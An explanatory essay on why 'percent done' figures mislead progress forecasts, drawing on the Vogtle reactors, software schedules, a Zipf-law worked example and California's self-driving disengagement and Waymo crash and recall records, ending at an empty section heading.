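# Why the last few percent of a problem mislead progress forecasts

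## What "percent done" counts and why the rest may differ

Forecasts of progress often start from percent done, the share of a building job, a list of tasks or a test that people have already dealt with. The rest is the remainder. A high percentage can make people think the end is much nearer than it is. In January 2021, Georgia Power, the utility behind two new nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle in the US state of Georgia, reported that the project was 90.9 percent complete, with $2.7 billion still to spend. A year later, after spending roughly another $2.4 billion, it reported that the project was 96.1 percent complete and still had $2.7 billion to spend. The Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), which outside engineers wrote for staff of the state's utility regulator, includes both sets of figures.

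The dates slipped too. When the company reported 90.9 percent, the approved schedule had the first reactor, Unit 3, running by November 2021 and Unit 4 a year later. In October 2021, direct construction of Unit 3 was 99 percent complete, according to World Nuclear News' *Georgia Power revises Vogtle in-service dates*. The following March, Georgia Power (2022) still reported about 99 percent. At the end of January 2023, fifteen months before Unit 4 entered service, Georgia Power (2023) put the whole project at about 98.5 percent. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024), Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, and the project cost more than $30 billion against an original estimate of $14 billion.

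Part of the trouble, according to the Vogtle Monitoring Group, was that the builders took credit for finished work before anyone had inspected it. Inspectors later found wiring that broke the rules for keeping safety circuits apart, and the repairs became new work that no earlier percentage had included. The group was hardly neutral, since it had been calling the approved dates unachievable for years. But the percentages and dollar figures come from the project's own reports, and the group's mid-2018 estimates for the two reactors, March 2023 and March 2024, were four months and one month too early.

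### A unit, a total and a weight

Calculating percent done requires a unit to count, a total to divide by, and a weight for each unit. The choice of unit alone can change the result a great deal. *What EVM Is*, a primer from the US Congress's audit office (GAO) on tracking projects by the value of the work finished, gives the example of a contract to lay four miles of railway in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks, the contractor has spent $2 million and laid one mile. The job is 75 percent done if measured in weeks, 50 percent in dollars, and 25 percent in miles. GAO uses miles and so expects a final bill of $8 million.

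Counting miles is a good way to measure progress only if the miles are similar. If the last of four miles crosses a river, having finished three is a poor guide to the time left. CMS's *EV Measures*, guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare, calls counting finished units objective and easy but limits it to production-type work on similar items. Project managers usually handle dissimilar work by giving each piece a budget, as GAO's *EVM Process* describes, so that pieces with larger budgets count for more. Without good weights, equal shares of the units may take unequal effort, and a small, slow part can delay the whole. Amdahl's law quantifies this effect in computing.

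But a percentage based on spending depends on the budget, which is also a forecast. In April 2019 Georgia Power reported that Vogtle was 77 percent complete. The Vogtle Monitoring Group divided the $9.9 billion already spent by the $17.1 billion then expected and got 58 percent. The group later put the overrun at roughly $4 billion. With that added to the total, the project had been only about 47 percent done by spending in April 2019.

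The total can also grow during the work. Vogtle's testing team began with 46,000 activities and soon had 52,000, but for a long time the project counted finished activities from the longer list and divided by the original 46,000. Sometimes there is no total. In Coding Horror's *On Our Project, We're Always 90% Done*, the programmer Jeff Atwood quotes a scene from a management book in which a developer says he is 99 percent done but has perhaps three weeks of "cleanup" left. Atwood objects that the developer has no list of what remains, so the 99 percent is not based on a known total.

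### Software projects that stay at 90 percent

Programmers have joked about this for half a century. Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on managing software, that coding is "90% finished" for half of the total coding time, and that debugging is 99 percent complete most of the time. In September 1985, Jon Bentley's column *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* included a rule from Tom Cargill of Bell Labs: the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the time, and the last 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. Bentley called it the Rule of Credibility, but programmers now know it as the ninety-ninety rule. Taken literally, the rule means that a project takes 1.8 times its planned length.

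An older, more pessimistic observation is that the time left until a project is complete tends to become constant. The Jargon File's *Ninety-Ninety Rule* credits it to the British computing pioneer Douglas Hartree. Vogtle's Unit 3 came close to this pattern. ENR, a construction trade magazine, quoted testimony from a state monitor that the unit's schedule was growing by nearly a month for every month of work.

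Researchers later named the pattern the 90% syndrome and looked for its causes. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, simulated a NASA software project and traced the syndrome to the combination of managers underestimating the job and not seeing progress well enough to measure it. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, describe a project that reaches about 90 percent on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time.

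Ford and Sterman's two real cases, both computer chips, had not reached 90 percent at their deadlines. One was apparently 79 percent complete at the end of its 34-week schedule. At that pace it should have finished around week 43, but it finished in week 81 because tests of the first prototype exposed major problems and tests of the second exposed more. The other chip was 73 percent complete at its deadline in week 39. Progress then halved from 1.8 to 0.9 percent a week, and the team finished in week 69. When Ford and Sterman modelled this second project, progress stalled even with ample staff and money. Errors discovered late were enough to cause the stall, because work already counted as done had to be redone.

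A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, makes the same point with a curve. The rate of work on a software system peaks perhaps a third of the way through, then slowly tails off. In the column's version of the curve, the product is 90 percent complete after about half the time. People spend most of the last stretch testing, which is when they discover what they did not know was missing.

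### A worked example: a million kinds of case

None of this needs bad management or hidden errors. Simple counting can produce it, if some kinds of case are much commoner than others.

Suppose a system has to handle a million kinds of case, and the k-th most common kind occurs with frequency proportional to 1/k. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, and the tenth is a tenth as frequent. Linguists call this pattern Zipf's law, because word counts in long texts roughly follow it. The builders handle the most common kind first and work down the list. How many kinds must they handle to cover half of the cases that occur?

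The answer comes from the harmonic sum, H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The first n kinds cover a share H(n) / H(1,000,000) of all occurrences. For large n the sum is very nearly ln n + 0.5772, where ln is the natural logarithm, so for the full million it comes to 13.8155 + 0.5772 = 14.3927. To cover a share p, the builders therefore need an n for which

ln n = 14.3927 × p − 0.5772.

For p = 0.5 the right-hand side is 6.619, and n is about 750. For p = 0.9 it is 12.376, and n is about 237,000. For p = 0.99 it is 13.672, and n is about 866,000.

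| Share of occurrences covered | Kinds handled | Share of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 750 | 0.075% |
| 90% | about 237,000 | 24% |
| 99% | about 866,000 | 87% |
| 99.9% | about 986,000 | 99% |

So a system that handles 90 percent of the cases that occur handles less than a quarter of the kinds of case. Both percentages are correct, because the first counts every occurrence while the second counts each kind once.

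A team that handles 1,000 kinds a week covers half of all occurrences within the first week and 79 percent by the end of the first year. A straight-line forecast based on that year would put the end of the job about three months away, but the second year adds only five percentage points. The team reaches 90 percent in its fifth year and 99 percent in its seventeenth, and finishes the list after about nineteen years.

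The rare kinds at the far end of such a list are its long tail. Each one hardly ever turns up, but together they make up a sizeable share. In this example, the last 900,000 kinds account for 16 percent of all occurrences, about as much as kinds 101 to 1,000. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare or extreme cases keep a large total weight however far out one looks. If the tail were light, for example with each kind turning up half as often as the one before it, four kinds would cover more than 90 percent of occurrences, seven more than 99 percent, and ten 99.9 percent.

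The example assumes that every kind takes the same effort and that solving one doesn't help with the next. In real systems, solving one kind often does help with others, because a good general method handles thousands of kinds at once. But rare kinds can take more effort than common ones. The kind at position 237,000 turns up about once in 3.4 million occurrences, so the builders may wait a long time for an instance to learn from.

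### Nines and the failure-rate scale

Percentage points measure progress poorly near 100 percent. Going from 50 to 59 percent success removes less than a fifth of the failures, while going from 90 to 99 percent, also a nine-point gain, removes nine-tenths of them. Engineers who care about reliability therefore count in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate: 90 percent success is one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so 98 percent success, a failure rate of 0.02, is about 1.7 nines. A service that people use a million times a day fails 100,000 times a day at one nine, 10,000 at two, and 1,000 at three. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, calls this progression a "march of nines".

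The work each nine requires depends on the tail. In the light-tailed list above, where frequency halves at every step, each further nine takes three or four more kinds throughout the list. In the 1/k list, the first nine takes 237,000 kinds and the second about 629,000. The third takes only about 120,000 because the list stops at a million and the builders are running out of kinds, but few real problems have a known last item.

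### Five kinds of remainder

When a problem is reported as 90 percent solved, the remaining 10 percent could be any of the five kinds below, or a mixture of them, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentage alone. Self-driving cars, the human genome and several measures of AI progress have records long enough to test which kind applies to each.

1. Equally hard per nine. Every tenfold cut in failures takes about as much work as the last one did, so progress that looks like a stall in percentage points is steady on the failure-rate scale.
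2. Ever harder. The next nine costs more than the one before, as the second does in the 1/k example.
3. Blocked until a new tool arrives. More of the same work barely touches what is left, and then a new instrument or method may clear a large part of it at once.
4. Faults in the yardstick. Some of the missing percent comes from wrong answer keys or bad counting, so the work may be closer to finished than the score suggests, and only repairing the measure will close the gap.
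5. Quickly falling because progress compounds. What people have already built speeds up the rest, and the last tenth takes less time than a straight line would predict.

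## Self-driving cars: miles between disengagements

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report how far the cars drove and how often they disengaged, meaning that the system handed control to the safety driver or the safety driver took over. Many people used miles per disengagement to judge how close the cars were to driving alone, but the measure misled them. In the early years it improved so fast that it made driverless cars seem imminent when they weren't. Later it hardly changed while Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, built up a driverless taxi service making more than a million trips a month in the state.

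### What the reports counted

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement in a car with a test driver as either a failure of the technology that switches off autonomous mode or a situation where safe driving requires the test driver to take control at once. In a car with no driver, a disengagement is any moment when the safety of the car, its passengers or the public requires someone to switch the system off. Each January, companies had to report every car's monthly mileage for the year to the end of November. They also had to state where each disengagement happened, what caused it and whether a person or the system started it.

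The disengagement reporting rule did not cover a good deal of driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a notice from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists driving on private roads, in other states and in simulations as excluded, along with systems below Level 3 on the car industry's automation scale, which need constant human supervision. Companies also did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which they need to charge passengers for driverless rides.

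Within the rule, the companies largely decided what to count. They train safety drivers to take over whenever the drivers feel uneasy, so many takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. Waymo replays takeovers in a simulator to find out what the car would have done, as the self-driving consultant Brad Templeton explains in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). When a replay shows that the car would have coped, some companies report the takeover and others leave it out, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). Of the 212 disengagements Waymo reported for 2023, the system started 21 and safety drivers started 191, so about 90% of the count began with a person's judgement of danger.

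Each team also decides which software faults are serious enough to make the system disengage. Good software constantly checks itself and issues warnings, most of them trivial. Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, guessed that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to count only the takeovers that mattered for safety, while companies reporting fewer miles might be counting every takeover.

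California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 change, describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the definition in the old rule is narrower. A company that followed the broad version could have reported far fewer miles between disengagements than one with identical cars that followed the narrow version.

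### Ten years of figures

The first reports covered the fall of 2014 to November 2015. Google's cars had 341 disengagements in that period, or one every 1,244 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving cars aren’t ready yet* (2016). The Robot Report gives 5,128 miles per disengagement for 2016 and 5,596 for 2017. Waymo reported 11,017 for 2018. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) lists 13,219 for 2019 and 29,945 for 2020. The distance between disengagements increased 24-fold in five years.

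The average then fell sharply in 2021, when Waymo reported 292 disengagements in about 2.3 million miles, according to the news site techyes, or about one every 7,900 miles. It had recovered to 17,311 miles by 2023. For 2025, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, gives 174 disengagements in 3,346,709 miles, or one every 19,234 miles. That was still more than a third below the 2020 figure.

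Miles per disengagement, in selected reporting years:

| Year to November | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | about 55 | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,214 | 160 | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 | about 5,200 | about 2,000 | about 1,030 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 | 2,022 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 | 5,034 |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | about 40,000 | – | – |
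| 2023 | 17,311 | no disengagements reported | 177,602 | – |
| 2024 | below 19,234 | – | below 60,682 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | 646 |

General Motors' Cruise started far behind Waymo. It cut its rate from about 18 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2016 to 0.8 in 2017, according to Claims Journal (2018), and had almost caught up with Waymo by 2020. The figures for Amazon's Zoox and for Nuro are more erratic. For 2018, techyes gives 0.50 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Zoox and 0.97 for Nuro. Zoox then spent two years at around 1,600 miles per disengagement, reported more than a hundred times that distance in 2023, and had lost two-thirds of the gain by 2025. Nuro's cars drove fewer miles between disengagements in 2025 than in 2018.

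Some of this is chance. Zoox's figure of 177,602 miles per disengagement is based on four disengagements. If disengagements happen independently at a steady rate, a count of four is consistent with a true average of about one to ten (a 95 percent interval), so the true figure could be anywhere from 69,000 to 650,000 miles. Waymo's record year had 21 disengagements, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 20,000 to 48,000 miles. The bottom of that range is close to Waymo's 2025 figure, so chance could account for much of the gap between the two years, but it can't account for the 2021 figure.

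The result also depends on which miles are counted. Waymo's 2023 figure of 17,311 miles per disengagement includes only the 3.7 million miles its cars drove with a safety driver. Adding the 1.2 million test miles they drove with nobody at the wheel raises the figure to about 22,900.

### Reading the early gains as near completion

A successful demonstration, like a good statistic, could make the technology seem nearly finished. Karpathy recalls a flawless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, three years before he joined Tesla. He thought the technology was very close. In January 2016, Fortune (2016) found it "easy to believe" from Google's accident record that the company was about to deploy fleets of self-driving cars, but it recommended the new disengagement reports as a clearer guide.

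Those reports soon encouraged similar optimism. In early 2018 The Robot Report took Waymo's 5,596 miles per disengagement as proof that the company was ready for the thousands of extra minivans it was ordering. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said it had moved from research and development to "operations and deployment", and the company hoped to launch a ride-hailing service in Phoenix that year. In February 2020 Claims Journal described a small service there for around 1,500 paying users, usually with a safety driver still in the car.

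Cruise's forecast was further off. In 2018 it claimed it would have cars in public use in 2019, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. In February 2022 Templeton still expected its night-time driverless service in San Francisco to open to the public "shortly". By then Cruise was reporting about 40,000 miles per disengagement, and Templeton argued that several teams were close enough to human drivers to be ready to deploy. He was right about Waymo, but in October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path, and Cruise lost its driverless permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

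Tesla first promised a fully self-driving version of its Autopilot software for the end of 2019 and then for the end of 2020. Elon Musk, its chief executive, also said that owners would be able to put their cars into a shared robotaxi network in 2020, though he later said this would depend on regulators. In 2022 Templeton, who used the software in his own Tesla, wrote that it needed full-time supervision. Tesla reported only one autonomous trip in California for 2019, of 12 miles, so the state's disengagement figures can't have misled anyone about the company or contributed to its missed deadlines.

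For Waymo and Cruise, the mistake was partly one of scale. Even in the first reports, Google's cars drove more than 99.9 percent of their miles without a disengagement, so all the progress since has been within the last tenth of a percent. In the Robohub article, Templeton roughly estimates that American drivers have a minor bump every 100,000 miles, a police-reported accident every 500,000, an injury every 1.5 million and a death every 80 million. The police-report figure is about 90 times Waymo's 5,596 miles between disengagements, and the figure for deaths is about 14,000 times as high.

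But the public reports did not establish how many disengagements would have become crashes if nobody had intervened, which a forecaster needed to know. Waymo attributed its 2017 disengagements to 19 unwanted manoeuvres, 16 errors of perception, 13 hardware problems, 9 software problems, 5 wrong predictions of what other road users would do, and one reckless road user. All but the last were the car's own failings. The 16 cases of "perception discrepancy" could have come from one common fault that engineers could fix in a week or from 16 unrelated, rare problems, and these would justify very different forecasts.

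### A flat figure while driverless service grew

The state began issuing permits for driverless passenger service in 2021. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, driverless passenger travel averaged less than 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022. The next quarter's total was more than 138,000 miles. The total passed a million miles in the fall of 2023 and two million during 2024.

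Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Between its 2023 and 2025 reports, its miles per disengagement rose by 11 percent. A forecaster who watched only that figure would have seen Waymo at its best in 2020, before it had any driverless passengers in the state, and in steep decline just before the service took off. (The service has since met trouble of its own. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported.)

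One reason for the flat figure is that companies move their testing to harder places as they improve. The market research firm IDTechEx noted that in 2021 Waymo switched to a new Jaguar-based vehicle and did much more of its testing in San Francisco. Waymo blamed the new vehicle for the fall in its figure. Templeton suspected that the busier streets had also contributed, but he could not separate the two effects because both changes came at once. Two years earlier, Waymo had warned that disengagements would follow whenever it entered new territory or taught the cars new skills, and called them a good thing because each one exposed a problem to fix.

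Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a car goes 30,000 miles between disengagements in the suburbs and 5,000 downtown, and the company tests only in the suburbs. The next year the car is 20 percent better everywhere, at 36,000 and 6,000 miles, but the company now does 70 percent of its testing downtown. The new average is

1 / (0.3/36,000 + 0.7/6,000) = 8,000 miles.

The car has improved on every street, but its reported miles between disengagements have fallen by almost three-quarters. Waymo's figure fell by about as much in 2021, although nobody outside the company can check whether the cause was the same.

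The other reason is that the disengagement reports leave out a company's best miles, its driverless taxi rides, once it has a deployment permit. Most of Waymo's 61.5 million miles never appeared in them. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) and its figures for the previous year show that driverless test miles across all companies fell from about 3.3 million in 2023 to about 550,000 in 2024. Cruise's exit explains much of that fall. But anyone looking only at the test reports would have thought that driverless driving in California was dying out while the driverless taxi service was in fact expanding.

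The count includes only what a company still considers unfinished, so its miles between disengagements can stay flat for years while the finished part improves and grows. The figure can also look perfect when things are going badly. Cruise reported no disengagements in more than 2.6 million miles of testing for 2023, the year it lost its permits.

### The case against the figure and for it

By 2020 the two companies with the best figures, Waymo and Cruise, were both criticising the metric. Waymo complained that it gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, who founded Cruise, called it a "myth" that disengagements were a meaningful sign of readiness for commercial service, and wanted reviews of large amounts of raw video instead. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project before running a rival called Aurora, argued that if the public judges a company by its disengagement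 rate, safety drivers feel pressure at the moment when they should be thinking only about safety. Templeton has similarly argued that a company should want its drivers to take over at the first scare, and that a public ranking penalises this caution.

These are good objections, but the companies did not apply them consistently. In 2019 Waymo said its falling disengagement rate showed that its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year after Vogt's complaint, Cruise celebrated having no reportable disengagements in the final quarter of 2020 and called it a tenfold improvement. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the criticism was valid and some "disingenuous", because the companies themselves were not explaining the circumstances of each disengagement well enough.

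The argument for keeping the reports was that the public had nothing better. In 2020 they were the only standardised measure of self-driving technology available to Americans, and Consumer Watchdog called them, together with crash reports, "a window into the state of self-driving technology". In 2026 the group used them to question Uber's plans for robotaxis with Nuro, whose cars had dropped from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646 in a year. The drop deserved an explanation, but Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi at the time, and Waymo had blamed a new vehicle for its own drop in 2021.

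Others wanted to fix the count through a California bill, *CA AB3061*, which would have made companies report disengagements from cars in commercial service as well as cars in testing. This would have added the missing miles, but companies would still have lacked a common definition of a disengagement.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on April 28, 2026, that end disengagement reports, which the department says gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report system failures that make a test driver take over, and cases where a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and needs a human to drive it away. They must also report total miles, crashes, and hard braking. Except for hard braking, which they report only during testing, these requirements also apply to commercial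 service, so the data still cover a company's miles after it moves beyond testing. But the new figures can't be joined to the old ones, so forecasters who want a long trend have to start again.

### The march of nines

In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy pointed out that a Carnegie Mellon University truck was driving itself on roads in 1986, and that self-driving was still not "even near done". He meant driving at such a scale that people no longer need a licence, which is far beyond the streets Waymo serves. He argued that there is a wide gap between a demonstration and a product where failures are costly. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only its first nine, and every further nine takes "the same amount of work". In his five years at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines".

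Karpathy said each nine takes the same amount of work, but people often retell this as a claim that each nine is harder than the last. If the work is constant, a team can estimate the work for the next nine from the last one, but if it rises, that estimate will always be too low.

Each nine takes the same amount of work if every unit of work removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. After an amount of work W, the failure rate is f₀e^(−kW), where f₀ is the starting rate and k is the productivity of the work, so each nine takes ln 10 / k, or about 2.3/k, units of work. This is a strong assumption. If the failure rate instead falls in proportion to 1/W, as it might when engineers have to fix increasingly rare failures, each nine multiplies the total work required by ten.

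Karpathy offered no data to decide between these. He didn't say whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre, or whether "work" meant engineers, money or time. Tesla reported almost no autonomous driving in California, so outsiders have no official data series to check his claim against.

The other companies' figures provide a rough test, and they better fit the view that each nine, or tenfold improvement, takes more work than the last. Cruise improved more than tenfold between 2016 and 2017, over about 128,000 test miles. Its next tenfold gain, from 1,214 miles per disengagement to 12,221, took two years. In the two years after that, it drove about 1.6 million test miles and improved a little more than threefold. Waymo gained 0.6 of a nine between its first two reports and only 0.8 over the following four years.

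However, test miles are a crude measure of work, and if later testing took place on harder streets, later progress would look slower than it was. California's record therefore can't rule out that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, but it gives the idea little support. The idea is best treated as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb.

Patel also suggested in the interview that developers spent much of the decade teaching cars to see reliably and show some common sense, which large language and vision models can now do from the start. A new application might then reach its first few nines with less work, much as an existing self-driving system can move to a new city without starting over. Karpathy agreed that the newer models generalise better, but he was not fully convinced. He said that they were still fallible and had many gaps to fill, and that he did not know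 how much of the old work they made unnecessary.

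## Self-driving cars: rare situations after driverless service began

A driverless car has no safety driver to take over, so people judge a driverless service mainly by its crashes and recalls. Waymo's crash record is very good and has been improving, but between September 2025 and November 2026 its cars drove past stopped school buses, stalled at dead traffic lights during a blackout, failed to stop for a flooded road and repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. Few of these failures caused a collision, so they barely show up in the crash figures.

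### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By that comparison, the cars had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone instead of 58 (95 percent fewer), and about 183 that injured anyone at all instead of 1,024 (82 percent fewer). Both counts include crashes that other people caused.

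Chance can't explain a gap this large, even though the count is only three. The true average could be as high as about nine (the top of a 95 percent interval), which would still be about 85 percent below the human figure.

The human benchmark starts from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and Waymo's rate counts each Waymo car involved. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. Finally, they raise the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this step, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. The serious-injury benchmark is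 not adjusted this way.

Waymo's remaining crashes are a different mix from those of human drivers. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark. Rear-end injury crashes were reduced less, to 88 from an expected 169, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Better driving by Waymo's cars may not prevent many of these, because other drivers probably cause a lot of them.

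*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund.

The IIHS researchers used a different method from Waymo's. Companies had to report even trivial incidents to the federal government, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. So the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost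 the same as Waymo's own figure.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied a lot between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that it was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures count different crashes, and IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, much of which is quieter than the streets Waymo serves. The IIHS study was also only partly independent, because the driverless mileage came from Waymo. No other company publishes enough mileage to calculate its crash rate.

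### What critics say is missing

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer known for his work on self-driving safety, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing total harm is only the starting point. Among other conditions, Koopman and Widen say the cars must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would be negligent for a human driver.

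Waymo's figures partly address the concern about vulnerable people. Its cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists. But children getting off school buses are too small a group to affect these averages, and the figures leave out cases where a car illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone.

Waymo's published reductions also exclude freeways, where several of its most serious recent failures happened. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison.

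### Failures that appeared at scale

Waymo has responded to failures both by changing how its cars drive, which is a capability fix, and by changing where and when they drive, which is a restriction.

| Failure | Cars recalled | What was rare | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, from September 2025 | 3,067 | A stopped bus that the software judged the car to be blocking | Capability |
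| Stalling at dead traffic lights, December 2025 | – | A power cut across much of a city | Restriction during the outage, then capability |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | 3,791 | Impassable water on a faster road | Restriction by weather and map |
| Freeway construction zones, April and May 2026 | 3,871 | Closed ramps and coned-off lanes | Restriction, then capability |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | 4,488 | More closures, and police slowing all the traffic | Restriction |
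| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | An officer briefly hidden from the car | Capability |

The school bus failure began in August 2025, when Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. After the update, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. By November 17 Waymo had installed a fix on every car and knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service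 in school districts, and that it refused, relying on the new software.

The violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The review is not a finding that the fix failed. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented another six. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

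At least one later violation had a human cause. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise the car from a distance, about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, also says that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

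Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant. When a blackout disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, so many cars sent requests at once that they had to wait in the road, blocking traffic. Waymo paused the service and later changed the software so that cars would receive information about regional outages and proceed more decisively.

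The flooding recall followed a single event in which an empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's response that day was limited to stopping its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

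NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six Waymo cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software, and began returning to freeways on June 25.

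The problem recurred just over three months later. Waymo reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic. After California's freeway ban, Waymo took its cars off freeways everywhere. It was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it announced that recall, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). A separate recall, over officers directing traffic, followed a collision at an intersection, and Waymo had already finished updating the software to fix that problem.

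### How a larger fleet meets rarer events

Suppose an awkward situation occurs once every 2 million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every 170 years. California's driverless passenger service covered less than 10,000 miles a quarter before December 2022, so at that rate it would have encountered the situation no more than once every 50 years.

By October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so they would have met the same situation about once a week. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars, so each car drove about 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, the 4,488 cars in the November 2026 recalls would meet the situation more than twice a week, and the 20,000 that Waymo reportedly plans to run would meet it about ten times a week.

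NHTSA's investigators reasoned in much the same way. They started with one media report of a car passing a bus in Atlanta, and concluded from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

A fleet's expected number of failures per week is its failure rate per mile multiplied by the miles it drives per week. If the fleet grows tenfold, its failure rate has to fall tenfold, which means adding another nine of reliability, to keep the weekly number of failures the same. The public could therefore see as many alarming videos as before even though each trip had become ten times safer.

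The calculation gives an average, but failures can come in clusters. Cars that share software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so the same roadworks can affect seven cars in one night. A forecast that treats their failures as independent will underestimate the number of days with many failures.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

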